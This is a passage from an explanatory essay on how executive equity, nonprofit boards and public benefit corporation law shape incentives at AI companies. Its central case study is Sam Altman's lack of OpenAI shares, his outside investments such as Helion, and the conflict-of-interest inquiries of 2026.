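# Executive equity, board control and claims of altruism at AI companies

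## Equity, votes and nonprofit boards: the basic ideas

Executive equity is the stake a company's leaders own in it, usually as shares or options to buy shares. Its value rises and falls with the company's, and for founders of successful technology companies it is worth far more than their salaries. Board control is the power to choose the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. In an ordinary company, each share carries both a claim on part of the profits and a vote, so people who own more of the company also have more say over who sits on its board.

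Several leading AI companies depart from this pattern and publicly explain why. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls its business. Former OpenAI employees concerned about safety founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of its board. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) groups both with other businesses controlled by charities or similar bodies, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the watchmaker Rolex. Leaders at both AI companies say they work to benefit humanity. Many of them also stand to grow very rich, although Sam Altman has run OpenAI without owning shares in it. Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but they can often find out who receives the money, who holds the votes and who can remove whom.

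### Why investors want executives to own shares

Economists treat the relation between shareholders and managers as an agency problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always act in the principal's. The principal can pay for monitoring, and the agent can pay for guarantees of good behaviour, called bonding, but some loss usually remains. Agency costs are the sum of the monitoring costs, the bonding costs and the remaining loss.

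Jensen and Meckling's main example is a founder who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the company's money on a perk loses the full dollar. After selling 5 per cent, the founder loses only 95 cents, and the loss shrinks further as the founder's stake does. Their examples of perks include office furnishings and "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They thought it a more serious problem that a manager with a small stake has less reason to make the effort to find profitable new ventures. Managers who hold shares lose some of their own wealth when they waste investors' money or miss an opportunity.

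The same list of indulgences includes the company's charitable contributions. To an investor who wants only a return, a chief executive who delays a product because it might hurt strangers is spending shareholders' money on something the executive values, much as with the furniture. An executive who owns shares loses money by putting anything else ahead of profit, whatever the reason. The usual argument for executive shareholding therefore becomes an argument against it at a company with a public mission.

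Jensen and Meckling also proved that if buyers foresee how a founder will behave after selling shares, they pay only what the company will be worth given that behaviour, so the founder bears the loss at the time of sale. By the same reasoning, investors who know that an AI company's board may put safety ahead of revenue should pay less for their shares, and have weak grounds for complaint if the board later does so. Anyone who already holds shares, including executives, gains if this restriction on the pursuit of revenue is later lifted.

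### When only one of several goals has a number

Shares reward only one thing, the value of the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when a job has several parts and only some of them can be measured. They began with the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Incentive pay can therefore affect which parts of a job people focus on, as well as how hard they work.

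The model gives a rule for how strong the reward on the measurable task should be. Leaving aside the risk that the worker bears, the best reward per unit of the measured task is

The net value of one more unit of the measured task is the value of that unit minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. To find the value displaced, multiply the units of the unmeasured task displaced by the value of one more unit of that task.

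If an extra hour of product work is worth 10 and displaces half an hour of safety work worth 16 an hour, the best reward for the product work is 10 − 8, or 2. If the safety work were worth 20 an hour, the best reward would be zero.

In a starker case, Holmstrom and Milgrom imagined a building contractor who divides work between finishing on time, which the homeowner can check, and taking care over details, which nobody can measure in a contract. Without care, the job is worthless. For a flat fee, the contractor will do a fair amount of work and willingly divide it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time shifts all of the contractor's attention to speed, which ruins the house. A flat fee is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

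An AI company's revenue and valuation can be measured, but there is no agreed measure of the chance that its next model will do serious damage. If safety resembles the contractor's care, the case for paying executives a plain salary is strong. That case assumes that executives are willing to do some safety work without a bonus for it, and that safety and commercial work compete for their attention. Where the two kinds of work support each other, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a stronger reward for the measured task makes sense because it also encourages the unmeasured one. Research that makes a model more reliable, and so easier to sell, may also make it safer. Safety and revenue seem to conflict much more directly in a decision about whether to delay a release.

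Dividing the work can keep incentives strong and limit the damage. In the model, the best arrangement puts the easily measured tasks into one job, with pay tied strongly to performance, and the hard-to-measure tasks into another. For a company, this is an argument for disinterested directors, meaning board members with no financial stake in the decision before them. The chief executive can have strong incentives to pursue growth, provided that directors who gain nothing from it can decide when to stop.

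### An invented example

Suppose that an executive owns 1 per cent of a company worth $500 billion. The stake is worth $5 billion. The company's researchers want to postpone a new model for more safety tests, and the delay would cut the company's value by 5 per cent, or $25 billion. The executive's personal cost is

*1% × $500 billion × 5% = $250 million*.

An executive who owns no shares in the company can't lose money on them, but may still face other pressures. Investors may push for the executive's dismissal, and the executive may own part of another business that sells to the company or depends on it.

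If the executive's payout is capped, the cost of the delay depends on the size of the cap. With a cap of $1 billion, the executive loses nothing, because the stake is worth more than the cap both without the delay ($5 billion) and with it ($4.75 billion). With a cap of $4.9 billion, the executive loses $150 million, and with a cap of $10 billion, the executive loses the full $250 million. A cap also gives the executive a financial interest in removing it. If the $1 billion cap were abolished, an executive with a $5 billion stake would gain $4 billion.

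If the executive has pledged 80 per cent of the stake to charity, the personal loss falls to $50 million and the charities lose the other $200 million. A sincere donor may mind the charities' loss as much as their own, or more, if the money would have paid for vaccines or for research they think vital. A pledge can therefore replace much of the selfish reason to protect the share price with an unselfish one. If the pledge has no date and no legal force, the executive can still keep the full $5 billion.

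The importance of the $250 million is easy to exaggerate. Suppose the delay spares the public an expected $25 billion of harm, the same amount it costs shareholders. An executive with a 1 per cent stake, considering only these sums, would accept the delay if they gave a dollar of harm to strangers more weight than one cent of their own money. With a 10 per cent stake, the threshold would be ten cents. A person with $4.75 billion also lives much as a person with $5 billion does. But some founders treat their wealth as a score or as capital for the next venture, and the last $250 million may matter a good deal to them.

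### Money and votes

Cash-flow rights entitle the holder to a share of a company's profits and of the price if it is sold. Control rights let the holder vote to elect and remove directors and to approve or block major decisions. Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside shareholders had no votes, and left the value of the right "to hire and fire the manager" to a later paper. For AI companies that right matters at least as much as the money, and lawyers can allocate control and cash-flow rights separately, in almost any proportion. The holders in this table are invented.

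| Holder | Share of the money | Share of the votes for directors |
|---|---|---|
| Founder who owns all 100 shares | 100% | 100% |
| Founder with 10 of 100 shares, at ten votes each; the rest have one vote each | 10% | 53% |
| Founder with 30 of 100 shares, in a company whose directors a charity appoints | 30% | 0% |
| Trustee with one special share that carries 51% of the votes and no profits | 0% | 51% |

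The founder with 10 shares has 100 votes, against 90 for everybody else. Companies call this arrangement multi-class shares, and founders use it to raise money without giving up control. The founder with 30 shares, by contrast, will be very rich if the company does well but has no formal say over who runs it.

The clothing company Patagonia separates cash-flow rights from control for tax reasons. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, describes the arrangement. One nonprofit holds the cash-flow rights and spends the income on environmental causes, while a separate trust manages the company and keeps its production in line with environmental aims.

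The power a vote gives depends on the order in which people can remove each other. A board can dismiss a chief executive who holds few votes, and the dismissal is final. But a chief executive who holds a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors who dismissed them, so the board has little power over that person even when every director is independent.

People who hold formal votes can also have less power than those votes imply. Eldar and Ørberg argue that when a company needs a lot of outside capital, its minority investors have leverage beyond their rights under its charter. Their main example is the OpenAI board's retreat in its 2023 dispute with Altman. Employees who can leave for a competitor have similar leverage.

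### Nonprofits and the ban on distributing profits

A nonprofit may make a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it, whether they are members, officers, directors or trustees. Because of this rule, which lawyers call the nondistribution constraint, a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its managers can still receive salaries, benefits and limited forms of performance pay.

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, explained in a 1980 article why such a ban might be useful, and Hwang and Lund still treat the article as the leading economic theory of the subject. Customers sometimes cannot judge what they are buying, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency can neither compare prices nor tell good treatment from bad. A manager who cannot pocket the savings has less reason to skimp than an owner who can, so the patient has some reason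 to trust a nonprofit hospital. *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann 1981) illustrates the role of nonprofits with services that someone other than the recipient pays for, public goods and complex personal services. AI safety shares some features of all three. The public cannot see how carefully a laboratory tested a model, and most of the people a failure would hurt have no contract with the laboratory.

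*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, denies that nonprofits are in general more trustworthy. It argues that managers who cannot pocket the savings from poor work can still benefit from putting in less effort. It also argues that an untrustworthy and inefficient provider gives up even less than an honest one by adopting the nonprofit form, so the form cannot serve as a mark of quality. Hwang and Lund object instead that contract failure cannot explain nonprofit control of breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can easily judge the goods. They suggest that a sincere purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve elsewhere, by giving managers a direction and staff a reason to care and to object. In their account, the purpose is convincing only if the organisation visibly gives up profit for it.

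At AI companies the ban also covers less than it may seem to, because it applies only to the nonprofit. A for-profit company under the nonprofit's control can still pay investors and give its employees shares, so employees may have large fortunes at stake while the nonprofit's board has none. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a charity to control a business. It may want income to spend on good works, as the owners of Rolex and Novo Nordisk do, or it may want the business itself to behave in a certain way, for instance to develop a technology responsibly. A charity that runs a company for income risks too little money reaching the cause. If the business is itself the mission, the risk is that commercial pressure changes how it behaves, which Eldar and Ørberg think is much harder to detect. They want the nonprofit's board to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the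 business, but they don't think it needs to be independent of founders and donors who have no such interest.

Directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to the organisation and its stated purpose. If they honestly judge that the purpose requires it, they may refuse a merger, hold back a product or dismiss a successful chief executive, even at great cost to investors in the business the nonprofit controls. Enforcement of these duties is weak. State attorneys general can go to court when directors divert charitable assets to private gain or away from the charity's purpose, but members of the public usually cannot, even when the purpose is to benefit them. According to Hwang and Lund, attorneys general generally lack both the resources and the incentives to monitor nonprofits carefully.

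### What a public benefit corporation must do

A company can also have ordinary shareholders and write a mission into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. In Delaware, the state code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter of such a company to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. A balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

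The form gives directors wide freedom. They are legally protected from shareholders who wanted the revenue if they delay a model for safety, and nearly as well protected from claims that they neglected the mission if they release it on schedule. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. In the invented example, the $250 million loss would not on its own disqualify the executive from voting on the delay as a director.

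Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a private company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion of stock. After a stock-market listing, it would fall to $2 million. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to members of the public harmed by the company's products, who also have no standing to enforce the mission.

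Disclosure requirements are also light. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring them and its progress. It need not publish the statement or use an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it. Giving up public benefit status has also become easier. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but the current version does not, so the general rules for changing a charter apply. Whoever controls enough votes can therefore drop the mission unless the company's own documents prevent it.

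### What giving up money can show

Anyone can profess good intentions, so outsiders look for conduct that a person with worse intentions would not copy. Spence (1973) worked out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* for employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. In his example, a less able worker produces 1 and an able worker produces 2. Schooling does not change what either produces, but each unit costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker ½. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

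A less able worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − *y\**, and will skip it if that is below 1, so *y\** must be more than 1. An able worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and will get the schooling if that is above 1, so *y\** must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. This works because schooling costs able workers less. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

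The same arithmetic applies to founders. Suppose that a reputation for public spirit is worth $1 billion to a founder because it attracts researchers, customers and friendly officials. One founder cares only about money, while another values a dollar given to charity as much as 75 cents of their own, so each dollar they give has a net cost to them of 25 cents. Both would gain from giving $500 million, so a gift of that size doesn't show which kind of founder made it. A $2 billion gift would cost the first founder more than the reputation is worth, but its net cost to the second would be only $500 million. Any gift between $1 billion and $4 billion distinguishes the two, because only the second founder would gain from making it. Above $4 billion, even the second founder would need some motive other than reputation.

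The details of a real sacrifice therefore matter. A founder who declines shares in a start-up that may well fail gives up much less, in expectation, than one who declines them when they are worth billions. A founder who only promises a sacrifice gives up little until they keep the promise, and even less if they can withdraw it. Spence's employers could also correct their beliefs, because they hired many people and saw how each turned out. Outsiders have only a handful of AI founders to judge, and if they misjudge one, they may find out late or never.

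Spence also noted that a signal can be informative about one quality and useless for another, because how hard it is to send may depend on the first quality and not the second. Giving up money is good evidence that someone is not greedy, but it is little evidence about whether they want fame or power. A large public gift is one of the surer ways to become admired. A founder who has enough to live on and wants above all to decide how the most important technology of the age develops can give away billions, keep the votes and lose nothing they care about. To outsiders, that gift would look the same as an altruist's.

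Evidence about whether an executive wants power has to come from the control rights. An executive who lets other people choose the directors risks being dismissed, and that risk should be harder to accept for someone who wants command than for someone who mainly wants the mission to succeed. This test can mislead, because a sincere founder who believes that any likely successor would be reckless also has a reason to keep the votes.

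## Sam Altman, a chief executive without OpenAI shares

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and has been its chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in 2023, but he holds no shares in it directly. Founders who run successful start-ups usually own a large part of them, and Altman has often mentioned his lack of a stake when asked why he does the job. The arrangement dates from March 2019, when OpenAI reorganised to take money from investors and had to decide which of its directors could share in the returns.

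### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal form suited both its mission and its need for capital. It set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, and left the board of the original nonprofit in control. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on the profits but no power to run the business. The employees' units were meant to work like shares in a start-up, so that OpenAI could compete for researchers.

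Unlike an ordinary start-up, the partnership capped returns. OpenAI agreed a maximum payout with each partner in advance, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. If a first-round stake of $10 million would have earned $3 billion without a cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion. A cap that high would affect payouts only if the company became enormously successful. The caps lasted until OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025.

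OpenAI also made every investor and employee sign an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if that meant they lost their whole stake. The warning appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork.

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission. OpenAI counted every decision on payouts to investors and employees as such a conflict.

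The rules gave a chief executive who sat on the board a good reason to hold no stake in OpenAI. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, which meant at most three of the nonprofit's eight directors in March 2019. Three directors worked at OpenAI, namely Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. All three could have taken units, but Altman would then have lost his vote on payouts and on any other decision that might hurt investors for the sake of the mission, such as holding back a profitable model. By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members, so at most two could hold stakes, and at least one of the three executives, who were all still directors, had to go without.

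Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reports the original explanation that Altman chose to hold no stake so that most of the board would remain independent of the company. That choice may well have been public-spirited, but it also let him run the business while keeping a full vote on how far the company should yield to the mission, which an executive with a stake could not do.

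The rule had a large gap because it covered only stakes in the partnership. A director with no stake in OpenAI but a $1 billion stake in one of its suppliers could still vote under it, and OpenAI had to rely on its general conflict-of-interest policy to handle such conflicts.

### What Altman received from OpenAI

OpenAI paid Altman $73,546 in 2022 and $76,001 in 2023, according to *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024). Sutskever, then chief scientist, received $322,201 in 2023. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual filing required of American nonprofits, lists $65,638 in pay for Altman in 2024, plus an estimated $48,036 in other compensation. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, received $140,000 for work that OpenAI put at five hours a week. These filings leave out equity pay, as Carson and Metz point out, so they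 may greatly understate what other executives earned.

Altman's best-known statement about his equity came in May 2023, when he testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee about regulating AI. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run a new regulator, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked if he made a lot of money, and Altman answered that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance and that he had no equity in it, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*. Fox News reported that he added, "I'm doing this because I love it."

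The answer left out a small indirect interest. Altman used to run Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups money and advice in return for a share of them, and through it he had some exposure to OpenAI. He called it "immaterial" in 2023, as Robison reported. *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company* (Burleigh, 2025) cites an OpenAI spokesperson who had put the interest at less than a fraction of a per cent and said that a sale had already ended it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview in October 2026 in which Altman spoke in the present tense of a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment. Either he had more than one such interest or one of the statements was wrong. At the valuation of about $850 billion that the press gave in spring 2026, a hundredth of one per cent of OpenAI would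 be worth $85 million, which is a large sum in ordinary life but small beside the rest of Altman's fortune.

For a time, Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund and had full control of its investments, according to BTW Media. The fund, which invests in young AI companies, raised $175 million from partners such as Microsoft, while OpenAI put in nothing, ThePrint reported. The general partner who runs a venture fund usually takes a share of the profits, so outsiders reasonably asked what Altman stood to gain. OpenAI replied that the structure had always been temporary and that Altman had not invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it. In 2024 he handed control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

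If OpenAI's account is right, Altman had control rights over the fund but no cash-flow rights, much like the hypothetical trustee with a special share. Control alone still has some value to an investor with stakes in hundreds of start-ups, who can benefit from deciding which other start-ups receive money.

### The 7 per cent that Altman did not get

In September 2024, while OpenAI was planning to change its legal form again, Bloomberg reported that the company might give Altman a 7 per cent stake. *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024) valued the stake at about $10 billion, when published estimates of Altman's wealth ranged from $1 billion to $2 billion. Altman told employees that the reports were "just not true".

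Taylor's denial was narrower. *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes a statement in which he confirmed that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission. He denied only that the directors had discussed specific figures or decided anything. Altman told the staff meeting that there were "no current plans", which did not rule out a later grant.

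At the same meeting, Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that his lack of equity worried investors. Jensen and Meckling would have expected this worry, because anyone who invested in OpenAI was trusting a chief executive who would lose almost nothing if the shares fell and who had most of his own money in other companies. The pressure to give Altman shares came at least partly from people who wanted him to care more about profit.

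Altman reportedly still took no equity in the October 2025 recapitalisation, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 7 per cent stake would be worth nearly $60 billion before dilution by newer investors.

### Nine companies that dealt with OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about Altman's other interests comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 12 May, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

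The largest of these stakes by far was in Helion Energy, a Washington state company trying to build the first nuclear fusion power plant. Altman confirmed in court that he owns about a third of it, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion, GeekWire reported. He first invested in 2015, became chairman the same year and put in another $375 million in 2021. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce electricity at a commercial price. The other companies included the payments business Stripe, the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences and the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman's shares in the discussion site Reddit were worth more than $600 million on the day it listed in 2024, and he had sold them by the end of 2025.

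The size of each conflict depends on Altman's stake, not OpenAI's contract. The table shows what he would gain if a deal with OpenAI raised each company's value by 10%, based on values that Reuters and GeekWire reported.

| Company | Altman's stake | His gain if the company's value rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | $1.65 billion | $165 million |
| Stripe | $633 million | $63 million |
| Reddit (on the day it listed) | more than $600 million | more than $60 million |
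| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | $26 million |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million | $320,000 |

Molo asked about Cerebras because OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with it. Altman's stake in Cerebras is so small that even if the deal doubled the company's value, his wealth would grow by less than 0.1%. The Reddit agreement was worth only $200 million to the two companies, but it came in May 2024, soon after Reddit went public, when Altman stood to gain or lose a lot from changes in the share price.

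### How a deal can pay the chief executive

In the largest example of this mechanism, Altman suggested that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in a House Oversight Committee letter to him (2026). The proposed valuation was roughly $35 billion, more than six times the existing one.

OpenAI would have paid $500 million and received about 1.4 per cent of Helion. The price of that small slice would have set a new price for the whole company. Altman's share, about 31 per cent at the previous valuation of $5.4 billion, would have slipped to about 30 per cent, because OpenAI would have received newly issued shares. His stake would then have been worth

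*30% × $35 billion = $10.5 billion*.

That is almost $9 billion more than before, or nearly 18 times what OpenAI would have spent. It is also close to the value of the 7 per cent grant that Altman had denied in 2024. The gain would have been on paper, and he could not have quickly sold a third of an unproven fusion company at that price. But a high valuation helps a company raise its next round of funding, and later investors would have had a well-known precedent for paying so much.

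A contract to buy a company's product can have a similar effect without an investment. Investors in a company with no revenue have to guess at its future sales, and they can guess better if one of the world's largest users of electricity promises to buy from it. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that a 2024 agreement gave it the opportunity to do so later. OpenAI turned down the $500 million investment but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used the agreement to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' summary of the *Journal*'s findings, *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Such an option can cost OpenAI little and still be worth a lot to Helion's owners.

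None of this proves that the deals were bad for OpenAI. OpenAI needs vast amounts of electricity, and a chief executive who has known a supplier's founders for a decade may spot a bargain that others miss. But Altman would have had nearly the same reason to recommend the investment if it had been a poor one.

Owning OpenAI shares would barely have changed that. If Helion had really been worth $5.4 billion before the investment, OpenAI's 1.4 per cent would have been worth about $84 million, and OpenAI would have overpaid by some $416 million. With a 7 per cent stake in OpenAI, Altman would have borne $29 million of that loss, against a paper gain of almost $9 billion. He and OpenAI could be protected from the temptation only if somebody else made the decision.

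### What recusal covered

Altman answers the charge of self-dealing by saying that other people handled the deals. Fortune (2023) reported that he told an interviewer in the summer of 2023 that he was mindful of conflicts and tried to avoid them. In court, he said of the 2024 Helion agreement that he was "recused from it on both sides", and he did not sign it.

Under cross-examination, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He testified that he had still asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. He also acknowledged that a "huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this work while chairing an energy company.

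Withdrawing from the final vote is standard practice, and it is a safeguard if the people who do vote feel free to refuse. They may not when the proposal comes from the person who sets their budgets and can end their careers at the company. The *Journal* reported that the $500 million proposal unnerved some employees, who stayed out of an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court. But OpenAI did refuse that investment, so the safeguard seems to have worked at least once.

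The Reddit negotiation was less clear-cut. Molo argued that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading it. Altman replied that the deal grew out of mediation under the threat of a lawsuit, that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best, and that the board would approve any final terms. He said other people from OpenAI were in the room. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", although most people would not say that someone who negotiates a contract has recused himself from it.

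In March 2026 Altman left Helion's board as Helion and OpenAI explored a larger deal. He no longer owes a duty to both companies, but he kept his Helion shares.

Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, defended Altman under oath, calling him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor has seen disclosures that the public has not, so his account carries some weight. But it would be awkward for him to criticize a chief executive whom his own board had kept. He also joined the board only after it had dismissed and reinstated Altman in 2023, so he cannot vouch for what Altman told the earlier directors. Those directors were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's investments, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions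 as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate if Altman disclosed more after his return.

In its tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit declared that in 2024 it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, required its directors and officers to disclose their interests every year, and enforced the policy consistently. It also declared no business dealings with its officers or with any company they control, for which the threshold is 35 per cent. These answers offer some reassurance, but the question about business dealings covers only the nonprofit, not the business beneath it, and a one-third stake in Helion falls just below the threshold.

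### What Congress and the states asked

The trial coincided with two political inquiries. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they have invested in. He asked for a senior OpenAI legal officer to give a briefing about the audit committee that the company's new board had set up to review such conflicts. He also requested every document about that audit committee and all OpenAI conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The deadline was 22 May.

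According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's nonprofit owned 26 per cent of the business after the recapitalisation, so it would indirectly have borne roughly a quarter of any loss on Helion.

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before it sold shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", PYMNTS reported. They also described his lack of direct equity as a danger to investors, because it meant his own financial interests had "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance. Three years earlier, in 2023, Altman had cited his lack of shares to the Senate as evidence of his good faith.

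They were thinking of pension funds and savers who hold index funds. A company worth $850 billion would soon enter the main stock indexes, so these investors would own it without choosing to and would bear the cost of any self-dealing, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. The argument is reasonable, but it considers only shareholders. Someone who worries that OpenAI will sacrifice safety to its share price would count Altman's limited financial interest in that price in his favour.

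The SEC declined to comment, and neither inquiry appears to have led to a public finding. In June a larger group of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns user safety, data and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

### Whether holding no shares shows good motives

Other prominent American chief executives have made a show of low pay by working for a salary of one dollar, usually while owning a large block of the company's shares. Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang studied such cases in *The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary* (2011) and concluded that the gesture was seldom a sacrifice. The executives tended to make up for the lost salary with shares and options, which attract less public attention. They also tended to be richer and more powerful than other chief executives already.

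Like them, Altman was already rich, but he also went without shares. A sceptic would have to look for a substitute outside OpenAI, and his stake in Helion is the obvious candidate. The dates don't fit a plan to replace the shares very well. Altman first invested in Helion before OpenAI had a chief executive's salary to give up, and he made his largest investment a year before ChatGPT appeared. More likely, he already had these holdings, and OpenAI's growth then gave him many ways to make them more valuable. Forbes put his wealth, which included no OpenAI shares, at about $4 billion in May 2026, at least twice what it had been in autumn 2024.

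How much Altman gave up also depends on the date. In 2019 he declined a stake in a business with about 100 employees and no commercial product, and he received a vote on the board's most sensitive decisions in exchange, so an outsider can infer little about his motives from that choice. By 2024 the stake in question was worth around $10 billion, several times everything he owned. A man who cared mainly about money would have pushed hard for it, and the best evidence in Altman's favour is that he still had no stake two years later.

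There are other explanations for Altman's lack of shares. OpenAI spent nearly a year negotiating its recapitalisation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Musk was accusing its leaders in court of enriching themselves from a charity. A $10 billion grant to the chief executive would have made both problems worse. Altman also hasn't renounced equity, and the board could grant him shares next year. In Spence's terms, a sacrifice so easily reversed is a weak signal.

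In the October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*, Altman called having no equity "this big trust-destroying thing" and said he wished he had just taken the stock. He explained that most people do not think about the world in that way. He had met the same disbelief in 2023, when he told a conference that he sometimes wondered about taking a single share so that people would stop asking about it.

Giving up billions can make people more suspicious of a leader, because they judge leaders partly by what they stand to gain. Everyone understands the motive that comes with a large shareholding. When there isn't one, people look for other financial interests, and in Altman's case they found Helion, Stripe and Reddit. Giving up shares is a convincing signal only if people can see the rest of the leader's finances. Altman's audience learned about his from a hostile lawyer in a courtroom, seven years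 after he became chief executive.

Altman could have shown more convincingly that he has enough money by selling his stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, or by pledging the profits from them to charity. Either step would be easy only for someone who cares little about wealth. He has sold his Reddit shares, but it is unclear whether conflicts of interest had anything to do with it. He may have decent reasons to keep his stake in Helion. As its largest backer, he could hardly leave without alarming other investors, and he may believe that cheap fusion power would do more good than avoiding a conflict of interest in OpenAI's purchasing.

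Whatever his motives, owning no OpenAI shares changes Altman's incentives. If a delay for safety tests cut OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, a chief executive with 7 per cent of an $850 billion company would lose about $3 billion, while Altman would lose almost nothing directly. His other investments weaken this effect a little, because a slower AI industry would need less electricity and fewer chips.

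Money may never have been the right test of Altman's motives. When a journalist asked in 2023 why Altman would work on something that would not make him richer, his mentor Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, said that many people do so once they have enough money, as Altman probably did. The other possible reason, Graham said, was "that he likes power." Altman told a 2023 conference that he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, including influence, interesting conversations and an interesting life. When *Vanity Fair* asked in 2026 whether he did it for power, he said this "would be closer to true" and added that he had the most interesting and most impactful job in the world and wanted to leave a mark.

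Altman has little formal protection if he does want power. He is one of eleven directors of the OpenAI Foundation and the only one whom OpenAI does not describe as independent. The Foundation appoints the board of the business and can replace any of its directors at any time. Altman has no special class of shares and no shareholder votes with which to resist. A founder who wanted above all to stay in charge would normally have insisted on both, as several of Altman's rivals have. But the nonprofit's board also had the power to dismiss him in November 2023, and when it did, he returned within days.

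## The failed removal of Altman and the weight of employee shares

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. By late the following Tuesday he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board. They gave way after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, not because a court or shareholders had overruled them. The employees had expected a chance to sell some of their shares a few weeks later.

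### The four directors and their reasons

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever shared the board with three outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it noted that its independent directors held no equity. But the outsiders had only three of the six votes, so they needed Sutskever, who did have a stake.

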